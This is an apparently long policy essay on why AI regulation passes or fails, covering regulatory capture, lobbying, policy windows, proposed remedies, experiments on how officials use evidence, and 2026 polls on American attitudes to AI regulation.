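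A growing industry does not necessarily gain political power. Callander lists four sources of that power: the votes of people who work in an industry or supply it, where those voters live, public sympathy, and money. AI developers have money, and he notes that the cryptocurrency industry used its wealth to become the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Public sympathy is harder for AI developers to win with money. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25 per cent rated its benefits as high.

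Callander also expects the earliest companies to gain political power first and to lobby for technical standards that suit their own products. Newcomers would then copy the established approach, because a different one might violate the standards. A safety law written around today's models could likewise keep out safer designs that nobody has tried yet.

### An agency with too little to do

In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, AI policy writer Dean Ball worries about a regulator that does too much. His example is SB 1047, the California bill that the governor later vetoed. The version he discusses would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety certificates from developers. Ball assumes that within ten or twenty years AI will threaten the income of well-organised groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that these groups can pressure regulators.

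In Ball's story, the feared catastrophes never happen. The division's staff have little to do except file certificates, and they want to show that they are useful. Parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask the legislature for help. The AI tutors probably run on the same models that the division oversees, because large general models tend to beat specialised ones. Legislators, who control the division's budget, ask it to look into the tutors. The division rereads the certificates and finds that a phrase like "reasonable margin of safety" is ambiguous. It demands the developer's records, perhaps sues, and is rewarded with more staff and wider powers. Ball adds that the division could have lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuned models, which are existing models that someone has trained further. That might have put almost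 any AI product for schools or law firms under its oversight.

This scenario fits Niskanen's account of agency growth, with an outside group pushing for it. Each step is believable, but the unions don't need a frontier agency, because they could go to the legislature or the education department. The agency would make their task somewhat easier, since it would already have technical staff and the developers' documents. But the cautious agency heads James Q. Wilson describes would probably stay out of a fight over schools. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out job losses, so a regulator bound by that definition would need new legislation before it could help the teachers.

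Ball would rather regulate what people do with AI than the models themselves, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a reason for caution. In its strategic model, one company builds a general-purpose AI and specialists adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialists can backfire, perhaps because the builder then leaves safety to them. Suitable standards for both can raise safety and performance, and leave the builder and the specialists better off than they would be without regulation. But the model leaves out political actors such as teachers' unions and budget committees. It shows where a well-behaved regulator should place its rules, but doesn't address Ball's objection that regulators won't stay well behaved.

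### Campaigners and developers on the same side

The R Street Institute fears the AI developers themselves, whereas Ball fears the groups that AI threatens. It casts AI-safety campaigners as Yandle's Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere, but says the two sides can produce a captured law without conspiring. The developers gain if a rule burdens their rivals more than it burdens them. For example, a compulsory audit at a hypothetical $5 million would take 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

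R Street thinks developers have a strong motive to seek such rules because they face fierce competition. It reports that five or six companies have taken turns in the technical lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Legislators depend on the companies for technical knowledge, and start-ups that haven't been founded yet can't lobby.

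The cost argument works only if the rule covers smaller rivals. SB 53's revenue limit exempts them from most of its duties, so the costs fall mainly on the incumbents. The fight over SB 1047 also fits poorly with R Street's argument. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, large parts of the tech industry fought that bill as hard as they could, although it required only basic documentation and review from the largest companies.

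R Street's second explanation, that companies support mild rules to prevent harsh ones, fits the record better. But if both support and opposition count as evidence of self-interest, no behaviour could count against the theory. The wording companies propose is more informative than whether they support or oppose the rules. A company that wants to burden its rivals should ask for duties that reach small developers, while one that wants to avoid burdens should ask for weaker duties for everyone.

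### Why governments may do too little

Public-choice theory gives at least as much reason to expect too little regulation. Protection from a frontier AI disaster would benefit everyone, including people not yet born, who can't vote or donate. By Olson's reasoning, such a group will organise badly if at all. Politicians would also get little credit for protecting it. If a rule cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent (again invented figures), the chance of a four-year term without one would rise from about 96 per cent to 98 per cent. Voters couldn't see that difference, even though companies would notice the cost of the rule in its first year.

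Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, but they can also use their political influence to prevent it. A developer that sells one model across the United States may have to satisfy the strictest large state. If twenty states each tried to pass a strict bill and the industry's lobbyists defeated nine in ten, about two would still pass. The industry therefore gains far more from one act of Congress that bars all states from regulating than from defeating a bill in any single state.

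Preemption also has sincere supporters. Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein have proposed a federal law to stop states from regulating models, and there is a fair democratic argument that Californians shouldn't set the rules for everyone else. Preemption with a strong federal standard could extend expert advice to the whole country. But if Congress bars the states from regulating and sets no standard of its own, nobody is in charge of the risk, and the companies get the outcome Stigler would expect them to pay for.

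People who sincerely fear China can act as the Baptists for deregulation, giving politicians a respectable reason for a policy that also saves developers money. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling AI oversight so that it can dominate the technology before a rival does. One premise of this belief, that China won't regulate AI, is false. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. But Chinese rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that China would restrain a model for safety.

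The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* tries to measure industry influence by counting cases that fit its patterns of corporate capture. It found 249 in 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Companies were bound to lobby at such events, and a case can fit a pattern without having changed any rule. The count shows that reports of influence are common, but it falls well short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

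### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies can also use their safety work to argue against rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives examples from both privacy and frontier safety. In 2021 Google told the EU that some privacy-protecting training methods would make it hard to comply with the draft AI Act's dataset requirements. Google also asked for an exemption for open-source software, and the final act largely grants one. Companies disagree about what "open-source" means for AI, so each has an incentive to promote a definition that covers its own models.

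Yew and Judge's most important example for frontier AI is testing. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes voluntary safety plans look sufficient. They also say the science of testing is too young for detailed laws. Amodei made this second argument about SB 1047 in 2024, calling the field's immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then becomes the priority, the companies help pay for it, and the safety plans stay voluntary in the meantime.

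Both of the companies' statements can be true, since a test may be good enough to warn of a risk but too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. Bengio and colleagues, who don't sell AI models, also report that tests have become less reliable. Still, immature science doesn't mean that governments should do nothing.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that calls for more evidence helped delay rules on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They want the first AI laws to produce the missing evidence, and they list 15 regulatory goals to that end. Their proposal suggests a way to judge whether a company is sincere when it says it is too early to legislate. A sincere company should welcome a law that forces it to publish its test results,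 so a company that opposes that law too probably just wants to avoid regulation.

### Laws passed after a crisis

Callander's race runs at a steady pace, but legislation often follows a shock. The usual account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, policymaking has a problem stream, in which people argue about what is wrong; a policy stream, in which specialists work on solutions; and a politics stream, in which elections and the public mood shift. A new law becomes likely when someone joins all three during an often brief "policy window".

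According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a crisis or accident can open a policy window, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", people who push an idea through the political system. A window can close when the crisis passes, a key person leaves, the problem seems to have gone away, or nobody settles on a single proposal, according to the Commons Social Change Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*. Experts should therefore have a draft ready, because they won't have time to write one after the accident. Legislators may well pass whichever draft is ready, even if it was written for a somewhat different problem.

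The shocks that open policy windows don't occur in proportion to the risks. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that people's bias towards vivid examples can lead governments to overreact in some areas and neglect others. Voters can picture a teenager harmed by a chatbot, but an AI-assisted pandemic has no victims yet, so it can open a policy window only if people imagine it or there is a near miss.

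Kingdon's framework explains laws better than it predicts them, because one can wait to see whether a law follows an accident before saying whether a policy window was open. A fair test would list the accidents first and then check what legislators did.

An unsigned reader comment under the Hyperdimensional essay uses the prospect of a crisis to argue against Ball. The commenter shares his worries but expects a scandal sooner or later. If a small agency already exists, it will give in to the pressure. If none exists, legislators will write a law during a moral panic, and it will be broader and worse, with all the same bad incentives. The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a hypothetical case of such a law, in which a hit film about AI killing everyone frightens the United States into banning whatever is doubtful. If Dickinson is right about the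 influence of large companies, a hasty law might not stay strict.

The reply holds only if a modest law satisfies the demand for a stronger one. A modest law might instead help angry legislators go further by giving them an agency to expand and a text to amend. Or, if the policy window closes once the problem seems fixed, a weak law can use up the chance for a good one. The commenter's argument is most convincing for laws that collect information, because legislators who already have two years of incident reports are less likely to misjudge what went wrong.

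### Remedies and the incentives behind them

Callander would have an independent agency regulate AI, and would set this up before the industry grows too strong. The agency's officials don't run for office, so they have less reason than legislators to please donors. In the United States, a later Congress would also usually need more than a bare majority in the Senate to change the agency's powers. Callander wants legislators to choose the agency deliberately, because otherwise companies will look for the friendliest of several agencies. Independence would protect officials from the teachers' unions Ball describes, but also from anyone who tried to stop them from expanding their powers.

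His other proposal is to set companies against one another. If the law kept the richest AI companies separate from those with many employees and a popular message, no single lobby would have all of these sources of political power. Rivals would also have a reason to expose one another's misleading claims, and legislators would learn from what they exposed.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, rely on the profit motive. In their regulatory markets, a government sets the result it wants, licenses several private regulators, and requires each developer to hire one. To reduce the risk of biological weapons, for example, an expert panel might license only firms whose tests can show with high confidence that terrorists couldn't get useful help from a model. Developers would choose between licensed firms on cost and convenience. Elected governments would decide how much safety to demand,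 and engineers would compete to find the best way to check it. These licensed firms are independent verification organisations, and bills in New York, Illinois, Utah and Congress contain their own verification clauses.

The obvious danger is that the developer pays its own examiner. If a verifier could earn an extra $10 million by passing a doubtful model, and its licence were worth $200 million, leniency would pay whenever the chance of losing the licence was below 5 per cent. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger, and point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and to Boeing's 737 MAX, whose federal overseers had far too little money for the job. They also say that competition needs enough developers to support several private regulators. Frontier AI has only a few developers, which may be the proposal's biggest practical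 problem. A verifier with five clients can't easily risk losing one, and the government will hesitate to close a verifier if there are only two.

The R Street Institute prefers private ordering, in which insurers and voluntary standards bodies would set the rules and developers and users would choose among them. A body that vouched for a dangerous model would lose its reputation and its customers. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as an example of this incentive working, but Hadfield and Clark treat them as a warning. Concern for its reputation keeps a firm careful when customers often see its mistakes. But a body that certifies models against a disaster expected once in fifty years could be wrong for decades and keep all its customers.

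Insurers stand to lose money when the developers they cover are careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers what might happen if the law required AI developers to buy insurance. Insurers might lobby to limit developers' liability, which would reduce insurers' payouts but weaken developers' reason to be careful. A private system that worked well might also leave the government without expertise. But insurers have sometimes developed a safety technology and then lobbied the government to require it, as they did with the airbag.

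A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Most laws last because repealing them takes effort, but a sunset clause requires supporters to make the effort to keep the law. That would restrain Ball's agency by making it justify itself every few years. But if Callander is right that the industry grows stronger with time, companies could get rid of a safety law by blocking its renewal. Legislators could avoid this by putting the expiry date on an exemption instead. If SB 53's exemption for smaller developers lapsed after five years, those companies would have to argue for it again, and the safety duties would stay in force if the legislature did nothing.

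### Five forecasts

Some of these arguments contradict one another, but between them they yield five forecasts that the record of actual bills can support or refute.

1. Legislators cut a law's scope and enforcement more than its principles. Few voters read a revenue threshold or a penalty clause, but the companies it affects do. The forecast fails if final texts keep the coverage and penalties that experts recommended and drop the stated aims.
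2. The duties that survive match what large firms already do. A law that made the biggest developers start something costly, such as admitting outside auditors, would count against this.
3. Public attention comes in bursts and favours visible harms. Laws about children or fake images should follow scandals, and laws about catastrophic risk should lag behind them. Steady progress on catastrophic risk in quiet years would be evidence against the forecast.
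4. Agencies' remits grow. A government office that starts with catastrophic risk should acquire other subjects within several years. If its remit stays the same or shrinks, Ball's story is wrong or at least incomplete.
5. Delay strengthens the industry. Similar proposals should come out weaker the later legislators take them up. A stricter law passed after years of industry growth would count against Callander even if a crisis prompted it, because he expects a strong industry to block such laws.

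## Experiments on how officials use research

Public-choice theorists mostly explain why a politician who understands expert advice might still reject it. A simpler explanation is that she never heard the advice or misunderstood it. Economists and political scientists have tested this on officials, usually with randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives some information. If the groups are large enough, a later difference in what they believe or do is probably due to that information. These trials dealt with tax letters, school programmes and road repairs, which are very different from frontier AI.

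### Mayors who heard about tax letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,818 newly elected Brazilian mayors at a training convention in Brasília in late 2016. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay local taxes. A local instructor showed the mayors a sample letter and went through the results of several trials. The main estimate was that the letters raised tax payments by 12 per cent.

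Interviewers phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors the researchers had invited, and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of the municipalities. In the control group, 32 per cent of municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points.

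Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended. At these rates, 1,000 invitations would lead about 380 mayors to attend and about 39 municipalities to change their policy. That is a good result for a short talk, but most of the mayors who attended did not change policy.

Finance staff reported almost the same effect as the mayors, so the answers are unlikely to be mere politeness towards the researchers. Mayors and finance staff also gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters work. It is less clear that the research itself persuaded anyone. Hjort and colleagues concede that a plain recommendation might have worked as well, in which case the mayors might have followed bad advice just as readily.

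Mayors in their final term were no less likely to attend, and there was no clear sign that they adopted the letters less often. If politicians mainly seek votes, as Downs argued, they should care less about policy when they can't stand again. The results are only weak evidence against him, because final-term mayors made up just 16 per cent of the sample.

### Successful trials that cities did not use

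American cities have a less encouraging record, even with their own research. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to government letters and messages. The cities went on to use a tested message in 27 per cent of cases.

This follow-up was observational. The original trials randomly assigned messages to people, but nobody randomly assigned cities to strong or weak evidence. The follow-up can therefore show what was associated with adoption, but is less able to show what caused it.

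The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict whether a city adopted a message. Collins (2024) notes in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25 per cent of the messages whose trial estimates were negative. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a communication the city already sent. If a department has reworded its annual letter, the new wording can stay in the template, whereas somebody has to decide to send a new letter again. Cost does not seem to explain this, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They attribute the pattern to organisational inertia. The researchers and practitioners they asked to predict the results had expected the strength of the evidence to matter more.

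Nearly three quarters of the trials led to no adoption, even though the cities had volunteered for them, the results came from the cities' own residents, and DellaVigna and colleagues describe the barriers to adoption as low compared with most settings. Some expert advice on AI will presumably go unused in the same way, so it would be a mistake to blame lobbyists every time advice is not adopted. A requirement that adds a page to a report companies already file may also be more likely to be enacted than one that needs a new office, although trials of reworded city letters are only a rough guide to legislation.

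### How far a new study should move an official

Suppose an official expects a school programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a new study finds a rise of 4. How far she should move depends on how sure she was and how precise the study is. The standard rule is

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

where *k* = *u*² / (*u*² + *s*²), *u* is her own uncertainty and *s* is the study's, both measured as standard deviations. If both are 1 point, *k* is one half and she should now expect 3. If the study's uncertainty is 3 points, *k* falls to one tenth and she should expect only 2.2.

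In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The officials could then bid for the result of a real study, using lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they bid the equivalent of about $36, which suggests they wanted to know the result. Those who saw a result moved their guesses about a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter of participants did not change theirs at all.

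The officials gave larger studies more weight, but far less than the standard rule for updating beliefs implies. One American study was about 38 times as large as another. If sample size alone determined precision, the weight officials put on the larger study, relative to their own opinion, should have been about 38 times as high as for the smaller one. It was about 5 times as high. Hjort and colleagues can't tell whether the officials trusted the small study too much or the large one too little.

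Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured both what people believed and how certain they were. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, of whom only 21 per cent were policymakers and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an imaginary school programme, saw two imaginary study results, and then assigned probabilities again. The experiment randomly varied whether the results included one better or one worse than the respondent had expected, and whether they came with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals (ranges that show how precise a result is).

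Respondents changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville simulated how a typical respondent with these habits would react to six studies. She would expect a gain of 4.5 points, where an ideal reasoner would expect 4.1. Her 95 per cent range would be 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2, so her overconfidence would be a bigger problem than her optimism.

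These data do not firmly establish either the good-news effect or the neglect of precision. Only 55 per cent of the measured values of *k* fell between 0 and 1, where a sensible answer should lie. Among those values, the good-news effect was small and not statistically significant, but it became clear when Vivalt and Coville allowed a wider range. The neglect of precision was clear in the narrower range but not in the wider one. Hjort and colleagues found no extra response to good news. The neglect of precision is more believable because it resembles what the Brazilian officials did with sample sizes.

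The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's sample were initially more optimistic about the programmes than the researchers were, and more certain of their views, despite knowing less about the programmes. The experiment found no significant difference in bias between the groups, but with about 80 policymakers it could easily have missed a real difference.

How advisers present a result makes some difference. In a follow-up, online workers offered more for a result with a 99 per cent interval than for the same result with a 95 per cent interval, although both contain the same information. They responded more sensibly to sample sizes. Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell (2023) studied a related weakness, officials' limited sensitivity to the size of a programme's impact. According to Vivalt and Coville, attempts to help officials with training or decision aids, including Toma and Bell's, have had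 some success.

### Evidence that conflicts with an official's politics

The school programmes in these studies were not particularly partisan. Danish politicians, by contrast, have long argued over whether private firms should provide public services. In 2014, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take part in survey experiments on this subject, and 954 did. Some of them saw these invented figures and had to say which school performed better:

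| School | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 107 | 32 |
| B | 47 | 9 |

School A has more satisfied parents, but a higher share of parents are satisfied at School B (84 per cent against 77). When the labels were neutral like these, between 73 and 77 per cent of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics, in this test and a similar one about road maintenance.

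Other councillors saw the same numbers with the labels "public" and "private". Between 84 and 98 per cent answered correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but only 38 to 61 per cent did among those whose views it contradicted most. Three of the four comparisons with the neutral labels were statistically significant. A sample of ordinary Danes showed a similar though slightly weaker pattern, so holding office did not make the councillors less prone to the error.

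The study is also known for finding that more evidence makes the problem worse, but this finding has much less support. In a third experiment, the councillors compared two rehabilitation services using one, three or five rows of figures. Prior attitudes distorted the answers more with five rows than with one when the private service did better, but the number of rows made no significant difference when the public service did better. Every row also showed roughly the same gap between the services, so the councillors received more evidence but not stronger evidence. A longer table also takes more effort to work through, and some councillors may have stopped calculating and gone with their opinion.

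In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen expect politicians to accept clear evidence eventually, because those who deny it for years will lose credibility. Their experiments lasted a few minutes, so they can't test this prediction.

Lee (2021), *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, reported a more hopeful result for American officials. Lee told a national sample of state and local policymakers what experts had established on three policy questions. Some of the findings were awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. The officials' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence whichever party it suited. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reproduced the published results almost perfectly. This makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show whether other officials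 would respond the same way.

In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and three co-authors report a similar experiment with 232 elected local officials. Each official read strong evidence (several large studies) or weak evidence (a single small study or an anecdote) about two of four policies: rent control, cash assistance, stand-your-ground laws, and a policing strategy called focused deterrence. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence hardly moved it. Ideology still affected how officials judged some of the evidence, with conservatives finding even the strong evidence on cash assistance less convincing. The researchers warn that partisan pressure may be greater in high-profile disputes.

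Differences in how the evidence was presented can explain why the Danish and American results seem to conflict. The Danish councillors had to work out the answer from a table, so they could make mistakes without noticing. The Americans read a statement of what experts had concluded, which is harder to misread. An adviser who gives a legislator raw tables to seem neutral may therefore be making a mistake. But the American studies measured what officials said in a survey, and those answers don't commit them to voting the same way.

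### Briefing legislators

Unlike a mayor, who can order new tax letters herself, a legislator has only one vote among many. Adam Zelizer's *The Effects of Informational Lobbying by a Legislative Caucus* (2018) extended the method to a state legislature, with a field experiment that randomly assigned which members received policy briefings. A caucus is a group of legislators with a shared interest, and when it supplies colleagues with research, it acts much like the helpful lobbyist in Hall and Deardorff's theory. Random assignment matters a great deal here because a caucus that chooses whom to brief will often start with its allies.

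Campaigners on AI risk also brief legislators. ControlAI, a British campaign group, counts the lawmakers it has briefed and those who have then backed its campaign. These counts show that lawmakers will make time for the subject and that some will take the political risk of a public position on it. Because there is no control group, the counts can't show how many of those lawmakers would have taken the same position without a briefing.

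The Brazilian figures illustrate how misleading it can be to count adopters. If the mayors who attended the session otherwise resembled the control group, about 42 per cent of them were using reminder letters at the follow-up. About three-quarters of those users would have been using the letters without the session, yet a campaign could have claimed them all as successes. A real campaign might do better or worse, but nobody can tell from the count.

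A campaign could test whether its briefings work by listing 200 lawmakers, briefing a random 100 now and the rest in six months, and comparing the two groups' public statements and votes before the second round. Even this would detect only large effects. If 10 per cent of the unbriefed lawmakers backed the campaign and 20 per cent of the briefed ones did, the difference would be only twice its standard error. Many lawmakers would also decline the meeting, which would make the effect harder to detect.

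### From tax letters to frontier AI

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. They warn that officials who change their beliefs may be less likely to change policy when a measure costs more, requires technical skill or is politically sensitive. All three conditions would apply to licensing frontier models.

Several trials had also measured what the letters achieve. Nobody can run an equivalent trial for a law against AI catastrophes, because the harm is rare and no group of countries can be left unprotected for comparison. Advisers have to rely on tests of models, near misses and expert judgement, which produce very uncertain estimates. Suppose one panel puts the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent, with a range of 4 to 6, and another also says 5 per cent, with a range from almost nothing to 30. The second estimate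 is a much better reason to fund more research before settling on a permanent rule. If officials neglect precision, they will treat the two estimates as nearly the same.

Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of their respondents to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Respondents gave research about 6 percentage points more when the evidence on cash transfers came with wide intervals. This is a modest reason to think that officials would accept laws designed to collect information.

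None of these experiments shows what officials do when two credible experts contradict each other. The mayors heard one message from an organisation they trusted, and nobody lobbied them to leave the letters unsent. Lee's officials heard findings that experts had already established. A legislator who asks about frontier AI, by contrast, may hear conflicting views from Bengio and LeCun, and she may suspect that campaigners and companies slant what they tell her, as advisers do in Crawford and Sobel's model. If strong research influences officials, a company that can afford to produce it will influence them too.

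In a legislature, the effect of a briefing also depends on how many members attend and how close the bill already is to a majority. If each of 101 members independently had a 40 per cent chance of supporting a bill, it would have about a 2 per cent chance of a majority. A briefing that raised every member's chance by 10 points, the same increase that attending produced in the mayors' use of letters, would lift the bill's chance to 50 per cent. With only 38 per cent of members attending, the bill's chance would be about 10 per cent. If each member's chance had started at 20 per cent, even briefing everyone would leave the bill with practically no chance. Real legislators follow their parties and committee chairs, so persuading a few well-placed members may matter more than raising average support.

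The experiments are a better guide for narrow factual questions. For example, researchers can measure whether a model helps a novice carry out a laboratory task, and report the result in a sentence, with the sample size. The Danish evidence suggests that officials are more likely to read such a result correctly if it doesn't yet favour one party's side of an argument. That gives advisers a reason to brief legislators before the parties take opposing positions on frontier AI.

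## Surveys of voters, officials and experts on AI

By autumn 2026, most Democratic and most Republican voters in the United States wanted the government to do more about AI, and the issue had not split them along party lines as abortion has. But voters can want more government action without knowing what any AI bill contains or letting the issue affect their vote. Pollsters mostly measure opinion and less often test knowledge. Their measures of salience (how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice) vary enormously with the question asked.

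### What people want

Support for regulating AI depends on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Choi (2026), writing for the Korean news service Newspim, reports that they did so even if the standards slowed development. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 per cent wanted more regulation. The words "independent" and "safety" probably explain part of this 20-point gap, because few people will tell a pollster that they oppose either. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) report figures in between. AP-NORC's *Most adults think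 AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers the speed of development rather than regulation.

| Poll | Dates and sample (2026) | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 US adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards? | 86% yes |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | October, 2,980 Americans | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | 76% yes |
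| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 7–15 October, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Should the government regulate AI more, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Nearly 70% yes |
| Navigator Research | Early October, national survey | More regulation of AI, or less? | 66% more, 12% less |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes, 8% too slowly |

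Most Republicans wanted regulation, though support was higher among Democrats. In Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's survey, 86 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans thought the government was doing too little, as did 73 per cent of people who use AI every day.

None of the questions in the table describes an actual law, with a fine, an exemption or a cost. One legislator could claim to have satisfied the 76 per cent by making developers publish a safety plan, and another by creating a licensing system. Politicians can therefore infer from these polls that passing some AI law is politically safe, but the polls give them little reason to choose a strict one. Legislators can give way on details such as the audits and penalties that experts recommend without contradicting any poll.

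More people want AI slowed than stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. According to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (2026), 30 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll would pause work on powerful systems until someone could assess their safety, and another 47 per cent would slow it down. The two polls are compatible because a pause is temporary. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent also called it important to keep competing with China, but 81 per cent put safety ahead of leading the race.

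Navigator Research also asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48 per cent, ahead of a new federal agency with 33 per cent and AI companies with 21 per cent. Supporters of independent verification organisations might welcome this result, though respondents might answer differently if told that, under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, developers would pay the verifiers who examine them.

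### What people know

In June 2026 the consultancy Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters how much they had recently seen, read or heard about AI, and 48 per cent answered "a lot", compared with 36 per cent for health care costs. These answers measure self-reported exposure. A voter may have heard a lot about AI from her children's school without knowing that SB 53 exists. To measure knowledge, a pollster has to ask questions with right answers, such as whether federal law makes companies test a model before they release it.

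The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said people relate to it. This fits Downs's theory of rational ignorance, since Theusch has already seen the film but would need to spend an evening reading a report on model testing.

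### Where the public and the experts differ

Caplan would look for voters' mistakes by comparing their answers with those of experts. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared the views of 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters. Both groups rated how likely and how damaging 18 AI risks were, including biased decisions, lost jobs, an arms race and threats to human existence. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and wanted slower development. A 2025 Pew Research Center comparison likewise found AI experts far more hopeful than the public about AI's effects on the country and on jobs. But majorities of both groups worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

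The disagreement about jobs looks like an example of the gloom about labour-saving change that Caplan describes. But his method depends on asking experts in the relevant subject, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of labour markets, though they know how models work. They may also be too hopeful, since they chose to work on AI and many earn their living from it. Anyone applying his method would need to ask labour economists as well.

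Caplan's account fits fears of catastrophe less well. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Anyone who accepts that figure has good reason to be concerned, so Quinnipiac's finding that 73 per cent of Americans are concerned about a threat to human survival is not evidence that they overestimate the risk. A pollster would have to ask both the public and researchers for a probability to show that. On regulation, Pew found no large gap between the public and experts for a theory of bias to explain.

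### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Officials' opinions can change quickly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats.

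Republicans and Democrats expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what the government should do. Much of the gap between the parties seems to concern the proper role of government, so extra briefings on the risks might do little to close it. Of the officials, 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 per cent felt well enough informed. Most expected AI to increase surveillance (83 per cent) and misinformation (69 per cent).

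These figures are out of date. Hatz and colleagues finished their survey before any state had debated a frontier AI bill like SB 1047, and local officials don't vote on such bills. After the 2026 elections Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who works for a progressive campaign group, predicted in NDTV Profit (2026) that members of Congress would fear opposing voters much more than they feared the industry's spending. Jacquez is not neutral in this dispute, and the fear he predicts would be justified only if AI decides how people vote.

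### How much AI weighs in a vote

Navigator Research has asked Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7 per cent included AI. The share rose to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October, the fastest growth of any issue on the list. AI was still far behind inflation (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44) and health care (41). The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a Marquette University poll in which Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

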